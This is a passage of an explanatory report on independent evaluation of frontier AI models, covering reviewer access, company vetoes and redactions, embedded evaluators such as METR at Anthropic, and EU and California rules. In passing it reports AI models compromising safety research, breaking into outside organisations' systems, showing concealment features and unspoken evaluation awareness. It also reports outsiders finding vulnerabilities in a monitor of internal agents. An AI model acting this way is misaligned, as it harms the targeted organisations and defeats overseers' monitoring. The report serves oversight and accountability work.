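Lack of time may be as big an obstacle as secrecy. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Reading one attribution graph of Haiku took Anthropic's researchers a few hours, so one outsider working full-time for a week could read perhaps a dozen. Interpretability reviews may make more sense after a release than before it, if the company keeps the model and its tools available.

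### Who chooses, pays and edits the reviewer?

Reviewers who need a company's permission for access can't be fully independent of it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts free model use from the companies it has worked with and needs their permission for future access.

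Anthropic could read METR's 2025 review before publication and asked for no changes. The March 2026 terms gave Anthropic a general right to veto the review. Anthropic did not use it, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future reviews. METR's published criticisms make it unlikely that Anthropic suppressed much in this case. But if a company can veto reviews, readers don't know whether it has blocked others.

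The terms on which companies give reviewers access differ and have partly improved. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an assessment of risks from their internal use of AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment as offering more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier reviews. OpenAI's conditions for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face were criticized by a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The reader praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent inquiry while imposing "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

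A company can also stop inviting a reviewer. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published. A British government spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

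There may be an innocent explanation, such as the export restrictions the United States had placed on Mythos 5 earlier in the summer. Either way, AISI had no right to insist. AISI had previously found Mythos 5 more likely than older models to compromise safety research, and outsiders lost the chance to see whether the next version did better on the same test.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work.

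Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Accenture may still do honest work, but its reassurances would persuade outsiders less than those of an evaluator that doesn't sell to Anthropic's customers.

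METR better addresses the conflict of interest. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

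UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes three tiers of outside evaluator:

- At the lowest, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Those in the middle receive more information and can publish without permission.
- METR is so far alone at the top. It can also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

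If METR's tools include the ones used in the steering tests, its researchers could rerun the suppression of evaluation awareness, add the missing control for distrust, and count Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness per investigation as well as per conversation. No outsider seems to have done such work on a closed model. Six people would have to fit it in among many other duties. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks, to which Anthropic compares the arrangement, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

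### What the new access has produced

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of a separate investigation at Anthropic, which had begun before the embedded scheme. Its researchers analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included models Anthropic had never released, which no outsider could have measured.

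Anthropic's redactions affected this report much more than they affected the 2025 review. Scripps News reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redacted material included some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly agreed with many of the conclusions, which makes it less likely that the company was hiding a disagreement. But readers have to trust METR about the parts they can't see, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

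METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such inquiries to examine what "motives" drove an agent and how training produced them. Anthropic has used features for concealment as evidence about Mythos Preview's motives, so an incident inquiry would be a good opportunity for an outsider to test that kind of evidence.

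One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR announced in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. Interpretability tools would also benefit from adversarial testing by outsiders, for example an auditing game in which an outsider plants a behaviour in a model and the company's own team has to find it.

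### What the law requires

Legal duties could protect reviewers from losing access when a company changes its mind, but the rules so far leave developers a lot of discretion.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. Apollo Research points out that the Code includes activations and gradients in adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators when their method requires them.

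California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

The most important dispute for interpretability is over what counts as "state of the art" in the EU Code. Charnock and colleagues class outside access to activations as more innovative than the state of the art, largely because no evaluator had tried it on a closed model. Apollo wants official guidance to class it as state of the art already. Charnock and colleagues expect their access levels to change as practice does, so one pilot in which an outsider worked with a closed model's activations and nothing leaked would weaken the main reason for their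 classification.
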